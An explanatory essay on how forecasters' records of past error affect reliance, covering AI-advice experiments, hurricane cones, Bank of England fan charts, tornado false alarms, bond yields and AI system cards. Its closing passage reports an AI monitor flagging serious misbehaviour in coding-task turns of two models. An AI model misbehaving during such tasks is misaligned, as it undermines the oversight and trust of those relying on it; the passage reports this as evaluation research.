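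In the second experiment, Lu and Yin told participants after 20 questions that the model had answered either 50% or 80% of them correctly. Over the next ten questions, participants' reliance depended mainly on this figure and no longer on how often the model had agreed with them. The summary figure replaced a misleading impression, even though participants never learned which answers had been wrong. But no group received feedback after each question, so we can't tell whether the summary worked as well as feedback would have.

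*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people identified cities from photographs with an AI that was always 70% accurate but stated an average confidence of 60%, 70% or 80%. In the first, 126 people received no information about the AI's performance, and only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. In the second, another 126 people practised with feedback on each answer, saw a summary of the AI's performance and read whether it was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Of those with the overconfident AI, 74% recognised that it was overconfident.

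With the feedback, people followed the overconfident AI's wrong advice less often but also rejected more of its right advice, and their final accuracy didn't improve significantly. Their trust in its predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on the rating scale, although the AI was exactly as accurate as before. Participants may have taken "overconfident" to mean "inaccurate". Because everyone in the second experiment received both the summary and the label, it's unclear which caused the change. Li and colleagues also ran the two experiments separately, so the people in them may have differed in other ways.

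None of these studies directly compares a displayed record with feedback on each answer, so whether one could replace the other is untested. A display may have less effect, because readers responded only mildly to large differences in the records of central banks and AI tools, and a figure based on other people's questions may seem less relevant than an error in the answer to one's own question. But a display can cover thousands of answers, while the students who received feedback had seen only four.

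An extension of Jones and colleagues' second experiment could test this. Before the fifth conversation, some students would read that the assistant had been wrong in all four previous ones, without learning the correct answers. The written record would have worked as well as feedback if about 61% of them then switched to the assistant's answer, as in the first experiment, and would have failed if the share stayed near 89%. Li and Steyvers's task would allow a similar test with a table of accuracy by confidence level. Participants who read the table at the start might do as well in their first ten trials as others did in their last ten, or they might still need to see the AI make mistakes before they used the table.

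## Uncertainty bands drawn from past errors: fan charts and hurricane cones

Like the Federal Reserve, the US National Hurricane Center and the Bank of England use their past errors to draw a band around a new forecast. The Hurricane Center's band is the cone on its storm maps, and the Bank's is the fan chart around its inflation forecast. As with the Fed's chart, readers don't see the earlier forecasts or how far off they were, so they may not realise that the band is based on past errors.

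### How the Hurricane Center draws the cone

The cone marks the probable path of a storm's centre over the next five days. The National Hurricane Center (2026) makes it in four steps:

1. It measures the distance between each past forecast position and the storm's actual position at that time. For the actual position it uses the "best track", the Hurricane Center's own later analysis of each storm.
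2. For each lead time, it takes the errors from the previous five years and finds the distance that contains two-thirds of them.
3. On a new forecast, it draws a circle with that radius around each predicted position, from 12 to 120 hours ahead.
4. It draws an outline around all the circles and leaves the circles themselves off the map.

The cone for 2026 uses errors from 2021 to 2025. These are some of the Atlantic radii, in nautical miles (one is about 1.15 ordinary miles):

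| Hours ahead | Radius in 2025 | Radius in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 39 | 39 |
| 48 | 67 | 62 |
| 72 | 100 | 95 |
| 96 | 142 | 134 |
| 120 | 213 | 200 |

Five days ahead, the cone is about 460 miles wide. It shrank in 2026 because the Hurricane Center's recent forecasts had been more accurate. Someone who remembers last year's wider cones could easily conclude that this year's storm is more predictable.

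The two-thirds figure applies to each circle separately. A storm that moves along the predicted path more slowly than forecast can be outside its circle but still inside the cone, and a storm that stays inside the early circles can leave the cone later. So the chance that the whole track stays inside the cone is not exactly two-thirds.

When the cone first appeared in 2002, the radius of each circle used to draw it was the average forecast error over ten years. If errors scatter evenly in all directions and follow a bell curve, such a circle contains about 54% of them. In 2007, the Hurricane Center switched to circles that contain two-thirds of past errors.

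In 2026 the National Hurricane Center changed its standard map to show warnings inland as well as along the coast, and it shaded the whole five-day cone in one style. It also tested a second cone that should contain the storm's centre 90% of the time, compared with two-thirds for the standard cone. If the second cone were also built from circles, it would be roughly 45% wider than the standard one. It uses ellipses instead, because errors in forecasting a storm's speed tend to be larger than errors in forecasting its direction. Robbie Berg of the Hurricane Center says this mostly makes the cone longer (quoted in Henson, 2026, *Check out the brand-new hurricane ‘cone of uncertainty’ graphics arriving this season*).

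The Hurricane Center says it bases the ellipses' axes on the 90th percentile of each kind of error. If it used those two distances directly, and the two errors were independent and normally distributed, each ellipse would contain only about 74% of storms. The axes have to be longer than those distances for each ellipse to contain 90% of storms. The Hurricane Center collected comments on the experimental cone until 30 November 2026.

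### How the Bank of England drew its fan charts

The Bank of England also first based its uncertainty band on its average past error. *The Inflation Report projections*, by Britton, Fisher and Whitley, describes a chart the Bank published from 1993 to 1996, with a shaded area around the central projection. The area extended above and below the projection by the average absolute error of the previous ten years, so inflation should have landed inside it just over half the time. Readers often mistook the edges for the highest and lowest possible outcomes, and they paid too much attention to the central line.

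The Bank replaced this chart with the first fan chart in February 1996. By 1998, its Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, was making the chart with the help of staff:

1. The committee agreed on a central projection, meaning the single most likely path for inflation.
2. Staff calculated a starting width from the errors of the previous ten years. The committee could widen or narrow it if the future looked more or less uncertain than the past.
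3. If a risk seemed lopsided, staff worked out how much it would change inflation, and the committee gave it a probability. Together, these risks determined how far the chart leaned to one side.
4. Staff fitted a probability curve to the three choices and shaded it in bands. The darkest band held 10% of the probability, and each further pair of bands added 10%, up to 90%.

The curve consists of two halves of normal curves with different spreads, joined at the most likely value. For such a curve,

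average outcome − most likely outcome = √(2/π) × (spread above − spread below)

Suppose the committee saw a 25% chance of an energy shock that would add 1.6 percentage points to inflation. This risk raises the average outcome above the central projection by 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4 points. That gap equals √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the difference between the spreads above and below the central projection, so the spreads must differ by 0.5 points. If the spread below is 1 point, the spread above is 1.5 points. The chance of inflation exceeding the central projection is then 1.5 / (1.5 + 1) = 60%, compared with 50% on a symmetrical chart.

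This lean, or skew, could matter a great deal. Exante Data's *Who knew about the skew?* quotes Deputy Governor Ramsden at a November 2022 press conference, where he spoke of a "historically large skew" as the Bank's way of quantifying the risk of higher inflation. A reader of such a chart couldn't tell how much of it came from past errors and how much from the committee's judgement.

### What the width leaves out

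Even a band drawn purely from past errors doesn't show whether the forecasts were usually too high or too low. It would look the same around the next forecast from A or B, the invented forecasters introduced at the start, although B's band should sit higher. The experimental hurricane cone separates errors in speed from errors in direction, but its ellipses are centred on the forecast, so they also can't show whether storms have usually moved faster or slower than predicted.

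The Hurricane Center publishes the distribution of its track errors on a separate web page, and the Bank of England explains the width of its fan chart in a note underneath. But television viewers who see a hurricane cone don't see the error distribution with it.

A band based on pooled errors can also be wrong for a particular forecast. The hurricane cone has the same width for every storm in a basin, whether or not the computer models' predictions of its path agree. Suppose that half of all storms are easy to predict, with two-thirds of misses within 60 miles, and half are hard, with two-thirds within 120 miles. If the misses follow the same bell-shaped pattern as before, a circle that holds two-thirds of all storms has a radius of about 87 miles. That circle contains about 90% of the easy storms and 44% of the hard ones. The cone is correctly calibrated overall, but it is too wide for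 the easy storms and much too narrow for the hard ones.

Researchers interviewed 12 meteorologists from the weather services of six countries outside the United States for Eastern Research Group's *Support for the Cone of Uncertainty Social and Behavioral Science Research Project* (2020), written for the US National Weather Service. All 12 were enthusiastic about a cone that would widen or narrow depending on how confident forecasters were in each forecast.

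The Bank of England's committee could make this kind of adjustment by hand, but its judgement might be wrong too. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) compared the Bank's fan charts with statistical models that estimate the range of outcomes from current economic conditions. The inflation fans were relatively well calibrated and the growth fans less so. The models did better in some respects, especially for extreme outcomes, which a band based on ordinary years is most likely to get wrong.

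### How people read the cone

Researchers have studied misreadings of the cone for almost two decades. An early example is Broad and colleagues (2007), cited in *Developing Experimental Probabilistic Intensity Forecast Products for Landfalling Tropical Cyclones* (Eicher, Halperin and colleagues, 2025). Eastern Research Group reviewed 56 academic and government works on the subject. Some people think the cone shows the area the storm will damage, so they believe they are safe outside it. Others think it shows the storm's size, and that the storm will grow as it approaches land because the cone gets wider.

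The second mistake is to read the widening cone as a growing storm. The cone widens because forecasts for five days ahead have missed by more than forecasts for one day ahead, so a reader who makes this mistake learns nothing from it about the forecaster's accuracy.

In a survey of more than 2,800 Floridians (Evans et al., 2022, described by Henson), nearly half thought the cone showed all possible tracks. Better-educated people were sometimes more likely to misread parts of it. Readers of the Bank of England's 1993 chart also took its edges for limits, so the problem isn't specific to weather maps. Readers may see an outline as a boundary regardless of the accompanying note.

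Hurricane Ian in 2022 is an example of the danger. Less than 36 hours before landfall, the official forecast had the storm coming ashore near Tampa Bay. Ian instead veered towards the right-hand edge of the cone and struck near Fort Myers, and its storm surge caused major flooding as far south as Naples, well outside the cone. Better calibration wouldn't have stopped people from assuming that places outside the cone were safe, because the cone covers only the path of the storm's centre and a large storm does damage far from it.

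Many people also focus on the line in the middle of the cone. After Hurricane Charley in 2004, a National Weather Service assessment found that many people had focused on the predicted landfall near Tampa instead of on the cone. The Hurricane Center removed the line from the default map on its website in 2009, but an assessment after Hurricane Matthew still reported confusion about the "skinny black line". Removing the line may also lead people to prepare less. Eastern Research Group describes an experiment by Meyer and colleagues in which people who saw the line prepared more for a simulated hurricane than people who saw only the cone, even if they lived far from the predicted path.

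Other designs have caused new misunderstandings. One experiment replaced the cone with moving storm icons on different possible paths. People stopped confusing uncertainty with storm size, but they thought the animation showed the passage of time.

Eicher and colleagues tested graphics that add numbers to the cone. Their first study analysed answers from 1,058 Florida residents, who each saw either the standard cone or one of four new designs for a storm called "Judy", modelled on a real storm from 2021. The new designs added the chance of landfall in each region and how strong the storm could be when it arrived. There were few significant differences in responses between the new designs and the standard cone. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated their own understanding of the standard cone at 3.98 and of the new designs at 3.60 to 3.81, a difference that was significant for three of the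 four new designs.

Those ratings may reflect familiarity, since most participants had lived in Florida for more than 20 years. After Eicher and colleagues revised the designs, participants in a second study understood some parts of the intensity forecast better. Most people preferred the extra probabilities to the standard cone, and nearly 90% wanted at least some percentages in their weather forecasts.

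This is encouraging for the use of numbers in general, but it doesn't test whether people understand that the cone comes from past errors. The added information was about the storm's strength and where it would make landfall, and a preference for percentages doesn't show that people would use them well. The cone's width is fixed, but the probabilities can adjust to an unusual storm because the model behind them combines the Hurricane Center's past errors with how much current track models differ.

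It's also unclear how much the cone affects what people do. Eastern Research Group concludes from earlier studies that the cone may be only one of many influences on decisions to prepare or evacuate, and that it has sometimes lowered people's sense of their own risk. Correcting a misreading of the cone might therefore change behaviour less than survey answers suggest.

### An inflation projection with and without a band

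The laboratory experiment that Ahrens and colleagues mention tested more directly how a band affects reliance. In *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?* (Rholes and Petersen, 2020), 245 participants forecast inflation over two runs of 30 periods. As in the other laboratory economies, their forecasts influenced the inflation that followed. Some participants worked in groups of seven, and others each had an economy to themselves.

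An automated central bank published either no projection, a single number for each of the next five periods, or the same numbers with a band around them. The table shows how accurate participants were and how often they used the projection for the next period's inflation, as measured by the 5-basis-point test from Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen's experiment.

| What participants saw | Forecasts matching the projection, groups | Forecasts matching the projection, alone | Expected miss, groups (basis points) | Actual average miss, groups (basis points) |
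|---|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 15% | 11% | 27 | 36 |
| Number only | 41% | 38% | 17 | 31 |
| Number and band | 34% | 25% | 30 | 34 |

(Without a projection, the matches are coincidences with what the bank would have published.)

The band made people rely on the projection less. In groups, use of the projection fell from 41% to 34%, which is significant only by the loosest conventional standard, but the evidence is stronger for forecasts two periods ahead, where use fell from 31% to 23%. It is also stronger for people working alone. They had nobody to coordinate with, so doubt that others would follow the bank can't be the only reason the band reduced reliance.

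Rholes and Petersen conclude that communicating uncertainty makes projections less effective, but adding an uncertainty band had little effect on participants' accuracy. It increased the average error in groups by about 3 basis points, and people working alone were about as accurate with it as without it.

The band also made participants more realistic about their own accuracy, which Rholes and Petersen treat as a drawback because participants stated more uncertainty. Those who saw only the number expected to miss by 17 basis points and actually missed by 31. Those who also saw the band expected to miss by 30 and missed by 34. Participants earned more for stating a smaller expected miss, as long as inflation stayed within it, so these figures aren't pure expectations, but the same payment scheme applied to everyone.

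The results don't show how people react to a forecaster's record. The band extended one standard deviation on either side and was calculated from the model that ran the economy rather than from past errors. The experiment also had no group that saw the same band with an explanation such as "our forecasts have missed by this much". Such an explanation could make the band more credible or draw attention to failures that a plain band hides.

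### The Bernanke review and the fan charts of 2026

After its large forecast errors of 2021 and 2022, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) recommended eliminating the fan charts. He argued that they had weak conceptual foundations, received little public attention and added little to what the Bank could communicate more directly.

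He proposed replacing them with a section on uncertainty in each *Monetary Policy Report*, the Bank's quarterly publication. Instead of a band made from past forecast errors, the section could show the Bank's errors themselves, perhaps as a chart over time, with an analysis of the recent ones and a discussion of the risks ahead. He also wanted the Bank to publish alternative scenarios, which show what would happen if, for example, energy prices rose further.

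The Bank of England accepted all of Bernanke's recommendations, according to MNI's *Bernanke Backs BOE Scenarios, Axing Fan Charts*. Aikman and Barwell (2026) summarised reactions from economists and analysts who follow the Bank, and retiring the fan chart was one of the main topics.

The Bank has since given scenarios a much larger role. In February 2026 it published them next to a central projection. In April 2026, when the conflict in the Middle East had made energy prices highly uncertain, it published three scenarios. Taylor (2026) points out in *Central reservations* that it published nothing that could be described as a central forecast. There was therefore no single path to draw a fan around. The Bank now also evaluates its past forecasts in a separate publication, the *Forecast Evaluation Report* (Bank of England, 2026).

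But the Bank still publishes fan charts. Its *Monetary Policy Report* of November 2026 contains them for inflation, growth and unemployment, around a central projection and alongside two scenarios. The Bank sets their width at each forecast horizon to match its errors from 2004 to mid-2026, excluding those made during the pandemic. The darkest band should contain the outcome 30 times in 100, and the whole fan 90 times in 100. The committee no longer uses the fan's skew to express its view of the risks.

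The Bank now uses scenarios to show how its current forecast could be wrong, and the fan shows how wrong it has usually been. In the central projection, inflation is 4.0% at the end of 2027, compared with 5.5% in a scenario with higher energy prices and 3.6% in one with weaker demand.

This makes the fan easier to interpret than the old mixture of past errors and judgement, but less responsive to current conditions. Excluding the pandemic is also debatable. It keeps one extraordinary episode from dominating the fan's width, but the 90% figure then applies only if no such episode occurs. Between July and November 2026, the Bank raised its own projection for the end of 2027 from 2.1% to 4.0%, mainly because of energy prices. Readers can't tell from a fan based only on average past errors that such a period is under way.

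### Whether to keep the fan

Bernanke's objections apply less to the 2026 charts than to the ones he reviewed, because the committee no longer mixes its judgement into them. His point about public attention still stands. If few people look at the charts, they can't do much to correct overconfidence in the central forecast, and those who do look may think outcomes can't fall outside the fan. A published record of past errors would show their direction and timing, which the fan doesn't show.

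Replacing the fan chart with a record of past errors could make reliance on the Bank's forecasts fall more sharply after a bad year. An error from 2005 affects the fan's width as much as one from last year, but McMahon and Rholes's participants reacted mainly to the latest errors.

The main argument for keeping the fan is that it gives probabilities. A company can use a fan chart to estimate roughly how likely inflation is to exceed 5% at the end of 2027, while a scenario only explains how inflation could get there. Two or three scenarios may also miss important risks, and *Making scenarios add up* (Brignone, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes statistical tools that Bank staff use to check for this. Anyone can also test a fan against outcomes by counting how often inflation lands inside it, which is hard to do with a scenario that didn't happen.

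Rholes and Petersen's finding that an uncertainty band lowers reliance on the forecast is a weak reason to drop the band. Their participants lost little accuracy and had a better idea of how far off they might be, which is probably worth more to most households and companies than agreeing on one number.

The Bank could also show both the fan and the record. Its November report already charts its short-term inflation projections from February, April and July against actual inflation, and the Bank notes in the text that September's inflation was 0.4 points higher than the July projection. That chart is in a different part of the report from the fan and covers only a few months. Drawing similar lines for older, longer-range forecasts to the left of the fan would let readers see the misses that determine its width.

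## Field evidence from false alarms and market reactions

Outside experiments, researchers have tested whether people rely less on a forecaster with a worse record when nobody has shown them that record. They have used differences in how common false tornado warnings are across American counties and in how well the Bank of England has forecast from year to year.

About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports that the National Weather Service has no procedure for telling the public afterwards that a warning was false, and doesn't actively publicise the yearly false-alarm rate. Residents therefore have to form their own impression of how often warnings are false.

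### Deaths and injuries

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter used data on US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to test whether tornadoes kill more people in places where recent warnings have more often been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the local false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, depending on the area and period used to calculate the rate. Simmons gives smaller estimates in *The Economic and Societal Impacts of Tornadoes*, of 10% for deaths and 9% for injuries. Tornadoes kill around 60 Americans a year, so a 10% increase would mean about six more deaths a year.

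These estimates control for each tornado's strength, path length and timing, the economy and population of the counties it hit, and whether residents had a warning and how early. These controls matter because other factors strongly affect the number of deaths. Sutter and Simmons (2010), in *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes*, found that a tornado in February kills more than 14 times as many people as an otherwise equal one in July. Mobile homes made up 7.6% of American housing but accounted for 43% of tornado deaths.

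The controls probably don't capture every relevant difference. In the same analysis, tornadoes with a warning 16 to 20 minutes ahead killed 57% more people than tornadoes with no warning. The most dangerous storms may be the easiest to predict, and the measures of strength may miss part of their danger. That is more likely than early warnings being so harmful. A similar problem could affect the estimates for false alarms. The results also depend on very few storms, since only 347 of almost 21,000 tornadoes killed anyone, and 41 caused half of all deaths.

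Researchers can test whether false alarms lead to more deaths by making people ignore later warnings if they look at tornadoes that struck without a warning. The local false-alarm rate should matter much less for these tornadoes, because there was no warning to ignore. If deaths still rose just as much with the false-alarm rate, some other difference between the areas would have to be the cause.

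Casualty figures also include people who died because they ignored a correct warning, but not the time that others saved by ignoring a false one. Sutter and Simmons value the time Americans spend under tornado warnings at about $3 billion a year, roughly two-thirds of the total cost of tornadoes. People who shelter less often where most warnings are false may be making a reasonable choice, even if some of them die as a result.

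Tornado forecasters face a similar trade-off. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017) reports that forecasters had raised their threshold for issuing a warning. A higher threshold reduces false alarms, but forecasters also miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. Comparing deaths before and after the change would therefore mix the benefit of fewer false alarms with the harm from later or missing warnings.

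### What people did after a warning

Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned households in 17 places within about a month of a tornado or a tornado warning and asked people what they had done. They completed 804 interviews and compared people's reported actions with their county's false-alarm rate over three years.

People were less likely to protect themselves where the false-alarm rate was higher. When the rate was ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking any action were about 18% lower. If 60% of people would otherwise have acted, about 55% would act at the higher rate. The odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower. The analysis controlled for age, sex, race, children, emergency plans, experience of tornadoes, trust in local forecasters and the number of tornadoes in the county.

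This evidence is weaker than 804 interviews might suggest. Everyone in a county has the same false-alarm rate, so the researchers had at most 17 different rates to compare, and they don't report adjusting for this. They also didn't control for how dangerous each storm was. Three places had just had a tornado in the second-strongest category, while in two others the warning had been a false alarm. Each three-year period included the year of the storm, so a false alarm in that storm could raise the county's rate and also give residents less reason to shelter. Only 11% of sampled households took part.

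Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four online surveys of about 4,000 people in 12 southeastern states. They asked whether people had taken physical action, such as going to a safe place or collecting supplies, after an alert about a past tornado. The controls included income, type of home, state and the number of warnings in the county. Here are both studies' results for ten extra percentage points on the county's false-alarm rate:

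| Study | Change in the odds of acting | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues | −18% | −29% to −6% |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 1 and 2 | +6% | −3% to +15% |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 3 and 4 | +3% | −6% to +13% |

The surveys by Lim and colleagues were large enough to rule out a fall of 18%, at least for the people and storms they covered. But the first interval in the table is probably too narrow, because it treats people from the same county as independent evidence about the false-alarm rate. The two studies may therefore disagree less than they seem to.

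Residents may also find it hard to notice the differences between counties. In the southeastern surveys, the average county had about 13 warnings in five years, so one tornado more or less would change its false-alarm rate by about eight percentage points. About 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning had been false.

Other studies that Lim and colleagues review also disagree. Lindell and colleagues (2016) found no significant link between people's experience of false alarms and whether they expected to shelter immediately. Paul and colleagues (2015) found that people in Joplin, Missouri, where false alarms were frequent, were slow to respond to warnings before the 2011 tornado.

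### The false-alarm rate people think they have lived with

In both survey projects, people's impressions of how often false alarms occurred were only weakly related to the official rates. Among Trainor and colleagues' participants, 65% rated the frequency of local false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, although most of the areas had false-alarm rates above 50%. In Lim and colleagues' survey, the average answer was 39 on a scale from 0 to 100. The actual rate averaged 87%, and its correlation with people's answers was practically zero.

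Lim and colleagues conclude that people overestimate how accurate warnings are. They may be right, but researchers in both projects asked how frequent false alarms were, not what share of warnings were false. Someone who gets one false warning a year and no others can truthfully call false alarms rare. People also defined "false alarm" in different ways. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 35% described a warning issued without good reason, which would exclude a justified warning about a storm that then weakened.

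In the southeastern surveys, people who thought false alarms were frequent did not rate tornado alerts as less accurate. This also suggests that respondents weren't estimating the share of warnings that were false. If they had been, those who gave higher estimates should have rated the alerts as much less accurate.

It is also unclear how these impressions affect behaviour. According to Lim and colleagues' summary of *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015), perceived false alarms and missed tornadoes both lowered trust in the National Weather Service and made people less willing to act on future warnings. But people who already distrust forecasters may remember more of their mistakes, and the study measured how people intended to respond, which may differ from what they would do.

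In the southeastern surveys, people who thought false alarms were more frequent were more likely to have acted, with about 8% higher odds of acting for every 10 extra points on the scale. False alarms may not have encouraged them to shelter, because people who go to the basement at every warning have more reason to remember the times when nothing happened.

Trainor and colleagues found that the actual false alarm rate predicted whether people acted, but they found no clear link between action and the rate people perceived. This is puzzling if a bad record affects behavior by changing what people believe about forecasters. People might get used to staying put without keeping count of false alarms. The actual rate might also be correlated with some other difference between the 17 places that affects whether people act.

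### Bond yields after accurate forecasts

Bond investors have more reason than most people to follow a forecaster's record. Besides their experiment, McMahon and Rholes studied how yields on UK government bonds moved when the Bank of England published its quarterly *Inflation Report*. For 72 reports from 1997 to 2015, they measured how far yields moved, in either direction, within a 24-hour window around publication.

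McMahon and Rholes combined the Bank's forecast errors up to eight quarters ahead into one measure of accuracy. They then compared reports that followed one, two or three quarters of above-average accuracy with the rest. The table shows how much more yields moved after accurate forecasts, presumably in percentage points:

| Bond | After one accurate quarter | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
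| One-year | 0.036 | 0.050 | 0.064 |
| Three-year | 0.031 | 0.036 | 0.056 |
| Five-year | 0.011 | 0.020 | 0.037 |

All three differences are statistically significant after three accurate quarters, but none is significant after only one. On this reading, one-year yields moved about 6 basis points more when the Bank had been accurate for three quarters.

The 24-hour window helps separate the report's effect on bond yields from other influences. Over a whole quarter, yields and the Bank's forecasts both respond to the same economic news, but much less of that news arrives in a single day. In those years the Bank also published the report about a week after its interest-rate decision, so investors already knew the decision. Some unrelated news still arrives within 24 hours, but McMahon and Rholes chose a full day because investors need time to digest a long report.

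But the window can't show why yields moved more on some publication days than on others. Nobody assigned the Bank a good or bad record at random, and other conditions changed along with its accuracy. In simplified form, McMahon and Rholes estimate

size of yield movement = α + ζ × good record + ψ × news in the report + controls

The coefficient ζ measures whether yields moved more after a good record, but not whether investors reacted more strongly to the same news. Testing that would require adding a good record × news term to the equation. The measures of news also seem to have a direction, such as a higher or lower inflation forecast, while the yield movement is only a size. A big change in the forecast, up or down, can move yields a lot, so these measures control poorly for the amount of news. The Bank may have had more to announce in the quarters when its record was good, which could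 also have made yields move more.

Forecasts may be more accurate in calm periods, because inflation is easier to predict when little unexpected happens. Markets usually move less in calm periods, which would work against the result, but a report may attract more attention when there is little other news. McMahon and Rholes control for inflation, output, unemployment and two measures of market uncertainty, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

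Near-zero interest rates are a more worrying explanation. The Bank kept its main rate at 0.5% from March 2009 until after the end of the study, which left short-term yields little room to move. If many of the quarters with bad forecasts fell in those years, yields would have moved less after bad forecasts even with investors ignoring the record. This could also explain why the difference is largest for one-year bonds. Repeating the analysis with only the reports from before 2009 would help check this, although fewer than 50 reports would remain.

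McMahon and Rholes see the results as support for the recency bias in their experiment. Their introduction says that the effect eventually stops growing as they look further back, but they report results only up to three quarters. Within that range, the effect is larger after a longer run of accuracy, which suggests that investors look beyond the latest quarter. A test of recency bias would need to compare the effects of recent and older errors.

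McMahon and Rholes also acknowledge that Hubert (2015) reached a different conclusion. Hubert found that central banks' forecasts influence private forecasters, but that the banks' forecasting performance doesn't explain this influence. But Hubert compared central banks' accuracy with that of private forecasters, while McMahon and Rholes compared the Bank of England's accuracy with its own average. Bond investors may also use the Bank's inflation forecast to guess what it will do with interest rates, and even an inaccurate forecast can help with that.

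### Living with a record and being shown it

These studies cover decisions that are hard to reproduce in an experiment. Tornado warnings concern people's own safety and arrive over many years, whereas the students in the road-salting game saw dozens of false alarms in one session. The bond study examines professionals with large sums at stake. If Trainor and colleagues' result is right, a poor record can reduce people's reliance on a forecaster even when nobody shows it to them.

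None of the studies shows how displaying a forecaster's record would affect people, because none compares people who saw the record with people who didn't. Tornado warnings didn't include the local false-alarm rate, and bond investors could look up the Bank's past forecasts at any time. People might also react to a displayed record even if they didn't react to living with it. For example, if a county's residents think false alarms are rare, telling them that three in four warnings end without a tornado could make them shelter less. The null result in the southeastern surveys therefore doesn't establish that publishing the rate would be harmless.

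The National Weather Service could test this by surveying people in tornado-prone counties and telling some of them, chosen at random, the local false-alarm rate. After the next warning, researchers would ask everyone whether they had sheltered. A third group could instead read that one warning in four is followed by a tornado, which describes the same record but sounds like a much stronger reason to shelter.

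## Putting historical error into evaluation reports and AI confidence statements

The National Weather Service doesn't tell the public which of its tornado warnings were false, but Britain's official economic forecasters publish detailed reports on their own mistakes. AI developers have begun to check some of their predictions similarly, but the results appear in technical documents rather than alongside the answers that users have to judge.

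### Forecast evaluation reports

The Bank of England published its first *Forecast Evaluation Report* in January 2026, after Bernanke recommended that its staff identify large errors and their causes. Staff measured the size of the errors and whether the forecasts tended to be too high or too low. They also tested whether better use of the information available at the time would have reduced the errors.

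The typical error in forecasting inflation one year ahead depends heavily on which years staff include. The last column shows the best update rate for a reader whose own typical error is 2 points, calculated with the earlier formula.

| Forecasts evaluated | Typical error (percentage points) | Best update rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–19 | 0.6 | 92% |
| 2015–25 | 2.4 | 41% |
| 2022–25 | 3.7 | 23% |

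The last column exaggerates the difference, because readers' own guesses were probably also much worse after the pandemic than before it. Bank staff avoid this problem by comparing the Bank's forecasts with others for the same period. Over 2015–25, a simple model that extrapolates inflation from its own past made errors about 1.2 times as large as the Bank's at one year ahead, and the average of outside forecasters made errors 1.1 times as large. Two and three years ahead, the Bank had no clear advantage over either. Coroneo (2025) ran formal tests in *Forecasting for monetary policy* and also found that the Bank's inflation forecasts beat common statistical benchmarks and roughly matched those of professional forecasters.

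These comparisons suggest that much of the extra error after the pandemic came from a less predictable economy. They are less reassuring if the other forecasters made the same avoidable mistakes.

The Bank's summary is also more favourable than its detailed results. In the summary, staff write that none of the alternatives would have outperformed the Bank over the decade, but a simple model forecast unemployment better, with errors 0.3 times as large as the Bank's for the current quarter and 0.8 times as large a year ahead. Anyone planning to use the unemployment forecast needs those figures more than the overall assessment.

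The Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the UK government's official economic and fiscal forecasts, has a legal duty to assess its accuracy at least once a year. Its *Forecast evaluation report* of June 2026 compares old forecasts for the 2024–25 financial year with the outcome. In March 2024 the office forecast government borrowing of £87 billion, but the actual figure was £152 billion. Part of the gap arose because the government later decided to spend more, while the forecasters had to assume that it would stick to its stated policy.

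Taylor similarly argues that the Bank's forecasts will justifiably miss if their assumptions fail. That is a fair defence of the forecasters' skill, but someone who wants to know how much the government will borrow is affected by the error whatever its cause. A useful record therefore gives the total error as well as the part that came from changed assumptions.

Many readers of a new forecast will never open a separate evaluation of past forecasts. The Bank of England's February 2026 *Monetary Policy Report* partly addresses this by including a box on the evaluation's findings in the same chapter as its new projections.

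### Labels for clinical AI

Doctors may receive a summary of an AI model's accuracy before they use it. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) proposed a one-page label with the model's purpose, version and test performance, along with warnings about its use.

The accuracy on such a label may not hold in another hospital. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured how often the model gave a higher risk score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't. Guessing would achieve 50%, and the developer had reported 76% to 83%, but the researchers found 63%. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed about two-thirds of the patients with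 sepsis. A label should therefore include where and when the developer measured the accuracy, and ideally the results from the doctor's own hospital.

### AI system cards

In a system card, an AI developer describes a new model's tests, risks and safeguards. Many of the results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compare the new model with its predecessor on the same tests. These comparisons don't show whether earlier cards accurately described how a model would behave after its release.

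It's also hard to work this out by comparing old cards. OpenAI warns that its tests and grading methods change, so scores from earlier cards generally aren't comparable with new ones. The scores it gives for older models may also come from later versions of those models.

Developers publish corrections. Nineteen days after releasing the Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the test incorrectly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 opens with a list of corrections made two days after publication. These corrections reveal mistakes in reporting, but a developer who reports a test correctly can still be wrong about what the model will do in use.

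In the Astra card, OpenAI forecasts how much serious misbehaviour to expect from Astra compared with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It had both models produce a new final turn for each of 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. An AI monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's, so OpenAI expects about half as much from Astra. In that part of the card, OpenAI doesn't compare any earlier forecast of this kind with what happened after release.

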